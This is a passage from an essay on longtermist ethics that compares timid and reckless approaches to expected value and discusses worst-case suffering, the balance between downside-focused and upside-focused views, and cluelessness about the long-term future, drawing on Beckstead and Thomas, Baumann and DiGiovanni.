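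A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept than a limit on how good they can get, as MacAskill and Assadi's example of a tortured Solar System suggests. But a view that limits only the good is timid about happiness and reckless about suffering, so a barely possible optimizer of suffering could determine the average instead.

The other common way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities. The simplest rule excludes any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but its answer then depends on how finely we describe outcomes. A 1% chance of a near-perfect future can also be described as a million different near-perfect futures, each with a one in 100 million chance, and the rule might exclude them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which sets aside the best and worst tails of the whole distribution and uses them only to break ties.

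Someone still has to choose where the tails begin. In the example at the start, the future is worth about 500 if the cutoff is one in 100,000, which excludes the perfect optimizer, and about a million if the cutoff is one in ten million, which includes it. The results are also very odd near the cutoff, where creating one life with a probability just above it is at least as good as creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below it.

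### What it costs to be reckless

On a reckless view, a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize beats any certain finite good, so the same chance of an infinite prize must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain, correctly, that nobody can create infinite value. They can build a utopia or keep looking for infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, grow ever more certain that it will fail, and never build the utopia. So an optimizer that strictly maximized expected value might produce very little value.

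In practice, the conflict may be smaller. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a civilization that survives and flourishes is probably in the best position to find infinite value, if there is any, so the same actions could be best either way. But our reasons for taking them would be strange. We would prevent climate change mainly because somebody might one day discover how to produce infinite value, and the harm to future generations would be a minor consideration.

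The average may not exist. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of gaining 2 and the same chance of losing 2, a one-in-eight chance of gaining 4 and the same chance of losing 4, and so on forever. Each possible gain adds 0.5 to the expected value and each possible loss subtracts 0.5, so the total depends on the order in which we add them. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that if the value of the future has a distribution with this kind of problem, expected value theory alone can't compare any of our options, including two identical ones.

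A firm limit on accessible resources would prevent this on views that measure value by what those resources produce, because it would also limit how good or bad any future could be. But we would have to be completely certain of the limit, since any chance that our physics is wrong could bring the problem back.

People who find recklessness implausible may not be able to ignore it either. If they give some credence to a reckless moral theory and treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, they might rank options by a weighted sum of what each theory says:

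u = α1·u1 + α2·u2 + ...

Here each u1, u2 and so on is the value one theory assigns, and each α is a positive weight. If even one theory sets no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit either, so the person's choices will be reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that we could take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty with a weighted sum. One alternative is to follow the theory we find most probable.

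I don't think any of these ways out makes the average trustworthy when an optimizer with a one-in-a-million probability contributes almost all of it. But the objections to timidity are also strong, so we can't simply discard the improbable futures.

### What does an action change?

Fortunately, we rarely have to choose between whole futures. We choose between actions, and what matters about an action is how far it shifts the probability of each future:

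value of an action = (shift in p1) × V1 + (shift in p2) × V2 + ...

An action that makes the perfect optimizer's future more likely by 10^-12 gains 10^-12 × 10^12 = 1, and one that makes the mixed society more likely by 10^-3 gains 10^-3 × 1,000 = 1. The two actions are equally good, even though one future supplies 99.95% of the expected value and the other almost none. Someone who wants to work on the perfect optimizer's future therefore needs evidence both that they can affect its probability and that it would be valuable.

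This makes it hard to say whether reducing near-term extinction risk is astronomically valuable. According to the standard argument that it is, if the future is worth U on average given that we survive this year, then cutting this year's extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × U, which is astronomical if U is.

Skeptics reply that this assumes too much about what happens after extinction is prevented. Preventing extinction this year clearly makes a worthless future less likely, but it may mostly lead to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which humanity dies out a few years later. In the example, suppose an action moves one percentage point of probability away from extinction. If all of it goes to the mixed society, the gain is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If it is split between the mixed society and the perfect optimizer in proportion to their existing probabilities,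 the gain is about 20,000, nearly all of it from raising the perfect optimizer's probability by two in 100 million.

Dividing the rescued probability proportionally seems the better default. None of it would go to the best futures only if surviving this year made later survival or success less likely by just the right amount, and it isn't clear why it would. Similarly, a safe birth takes hours but can add decades to a child's life expectancy, because children who survive birth usually live about as long as anyone else.

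Still, the skeptics have a point, because the worlds we rescue may not be typical. In MacAskill and Trammell's example of a well-run world and a badly run one, a catastrophe that only we could prevent suggests that we live in the badly run one. If the yearly danger stays as high as in some of Thorstad's and Tarsney's calculations, U may not be astronomical.

### When the extremes are the same size

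Preventing extinction also makes terrible futures more likely, since nobody can cause astronomical suffering if nobody is around. If we consider only the two extremes, the expected value is

p(good) × V(good) − p(bad) × V(bad)

Suppose that V(good) and V(bad) are both 10^12, as they could be for a classical utilitarian if H equals D. The balance is then the probability of the good extreme minus the probability of the bad one, multiplied by 10^12. If the good extreme has a one-in-a-million chance and the bad one has a one-in-ten-million chance, the balance is +900,000. If the bad extreme instead has a two-in-a-million chance, the balance is −1,000,000.

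The mixed society's 500 doesn't affect the sign in either case, and could do so only if the two probabilities were within about five parts in ten billion of each other. So if physics treats pleasure and pain alike, we can't use it to determine whether the expected value is positive or negative. We would have to forecast what future people will want and how their conflicts will end, and those forecasts would have to be impossibly precise when the probabilities are close. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight would need the good extreme to be more than ten times as likely as the bad one for the expected value to be positive.

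Hardly anyone wants dolorium for its own sake, which is some reason to think the good extreme is more likely. Crawford suggests that there are many ways for the future to go badly and fewer for it to go well, but most of the bad ways would fall far short of a universe filled with agony.

The bigger problem is that comparing only the two perfect optimizers leaves out the futures between those extremes, which could matter more than either. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that agents carry out threats, using 1% of all resources to cause the worst possible suffering. The harm would be 10^10, so the expected harm is 10^7, ten times what the perfect optimizer of happiness contributes.

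Downside-focused moral views are those that, given what we know about the world, recommend working mainly to prevent bad futures, while upside-focused views recommend working mainly to bring about very good ones. The distinction depends partly on facts. A classical utilitarian who thought great happiness was almost impossible to bring about, but great suffering was easy to prevent, would be downside-focused in practice.

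Downside-focused and upside-focused people would try to change different things. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it is now, with one unit of suffering, and a 10% chance that space settlement causes a million units. Turning the Earth-only future into a small paradise would prevent 0.1 expected units of suffering, while cutting the chance of the space settlement disaster by one percentage point would prevent 10,000. A downside-focused person would therefore work on preventing the disaster and leave creating a paradise to others. An upside-focused person might care most about creating a paradise that fills the galaxies.

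They can still agree about many particular problems. If 99% of people in some future would be very happy and 1% would be in misery, almost everyone would want to fix whatever causes the misery. They would disagree only if the sole remedy were to prevent that whole future.

### Do worst cases dominate expected suffering?

If a few terrible scenarios account for most expected suffering, people who want to reduce it should perhaps concentrate on those. Baumann examines whether they do in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). One possible test is whether the worst 1% of outcomes contain more than half of all expected suffering. Another uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality usually applied to incomes. It is 0 if every outcome contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 if a tiny fraction of outcomes contains nearly all of it. Baumann suggests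 that worst cases dominate if the coefficient is at least 0.75.

Comparing final outcomes could be misleading, since they might differ enormously just because we don't know how big the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. Baumann prefers to compare the states that civilization might settle into, which differ in who has power, how well groups cooperate and what technology they have. We can then ask how much suffering to expect from each state.

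That amount may be the product of many independent factors, in which case it roughly follows a lognormal distribution. The crucial number is σ, which measures the distribution's spread. Baumann gives the Gini coefficients for σ = 1 and σ = 2, and the other figures in the table follow from the same distribution.

| σ | 99th percentile compared with the median | Gini coefficient | Share of suffering in the worst 1% | Share in the worst 5% |
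|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as bad | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | about 100 times | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | about 1,000 times | 0.97 | 75% | 91% |

When σ is 2, the worst cases dominate by the Gini test but not by the other test, because the worst 1% of outcomes contain only 37% of the suffering. So part of the disagreement could be about how to define "dominate".

Baumann looks at other kinds of harm for guidance. Deaths in war follow a heavy-tailed distribution, so focusing on preventing the largest wars makes some sense. With crime, it is unclear whether the worst offences do most of the harm, and police forces spend much but not all of their budget on them. Even today's animal suffering may be less concentrated than it looks, because fishing and insect farming could rival factory farming. Baumann also thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. Baumann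 concludes that we should devote a significant share of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

This is a sensible policy, but Baumann's own numbers allow a stronger conclusion. Baumann isn't sure that expected suffering varies between these states by more than about six orders of magnitude. But if the 99th percentile is a million times as bad as the 1st, σ is about 3, and the worst 1% of outcomes contain three-quarters of the suffering. The argument about actions supports a balanced approach better. Some scenarios may contain so much suffering precisely because it is hard to prevent there, and Baumann gives a scenario's tractability as much weight as its size.

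### Acting as if the stakes are high

Forethought also uses stakes to decide which possibilities to act on. In the earlier example, a person had a billionth of the world's power. If many kinds of minds would agree, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 did as much good as becoming a hundred times as powerful would if almost none agreed. If this person could instead raise the chance of survival by one in 10,000, they should work on survival unless they think near-total disagreement is more than ten times as likely as broad agreement.

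Forethought adds a second reason, which it calls much more debatable. MacAskill thinks that if minds don't converge, his own values after reflection would probably be closer to today's common sense and include fewer cosmic ambitions. He would then care less about distant galaxies, so less would be at stake for him. This reason doesn't apply to readers who expect to keep caring about those galaxies.

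The first reason resembles fanaticism, since it favors the scenario in which we can do more good. But the stakes differ by a factor of about ten, and neither scenario is extremely improbable. A moderate error in either probability would therefore matter much less than in the trillion-point example.

### Could any precise probability be justified?

All of these calculations require probabilities, and some people who have studied the question think we can't justify precise ones. After modelling how altruists and fanatics might spread, Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. A vast number of factors will interact to shape the future, and we don't yet know what many of them are. The further ahead we look, the less we can learn from today's societies.

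If we can't narrow a probability to one number, we could use a range. Suppose our evidence is consistent with anything from one in ten million to one in 100,000 for each of the two extremes. The balance could then be anywhere from about −10 million to +10 million. More calculation won't narrow this range, and choosing the midpoint, zero, would suggest we know the two extremes cancel out.

DiGiovanni (2025) takes this further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. We haven't thought of many of the futures our actions could lead to, and we can't trust our intuitions to allow for them accurately enough. DiGiovanni therefore represents the value of each strategy as imprecise, and argues that these values are too imprecise for someone who cares about everyone equally to say which of any two strategies is better.

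A single overlooked possibility can reverse a conclusion. Spreading concern about suffering would have looked like a safe way to reduce suffering until someone thought of threats that exploit such concern. Surrogate goals might reverse the conclusion again, and there could be other considerations nobody has found.

We have to choose an option even if we refuse to compare them, so some people reply that we should still act as if we had precise probabilities. But having to choose doesn't show that one option is better. Magnus Vinding argues instead, in Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), that radical uncertainty about outcomes needn't imply equally radical uncertainty about strategies. A chess player, for example, may have no idea how a game will end and still know better than to give away the queen. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because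 chess players have learned from millions of finished games, while nobody has seen how a galactic civilization turns out. Vinding also describes the impact of work on s-risks as "double-tailed", so an attempt to prevent terrible outcomes could itself do extreme harm.

People who work professionally on s-risks are divided on this question. Jesse Clifton, whose research on costly conflict appears in an earlier section, led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that we are "clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, meaning that we can't tell whether they reduce or increase expected suffering. The other researchers on the center's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. The center continued working to reduce conflict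 between powerful AI systems.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument and asked for direct critiques. Crawford offers less drastic advice, recommending better forecasting and actions that robustly lower the risk of a negative future. But if DiGiovanni is right, we can't yet identify such actions, because to call an action robust we must assume that the possibilities we have missed wouldn't change our verdict.
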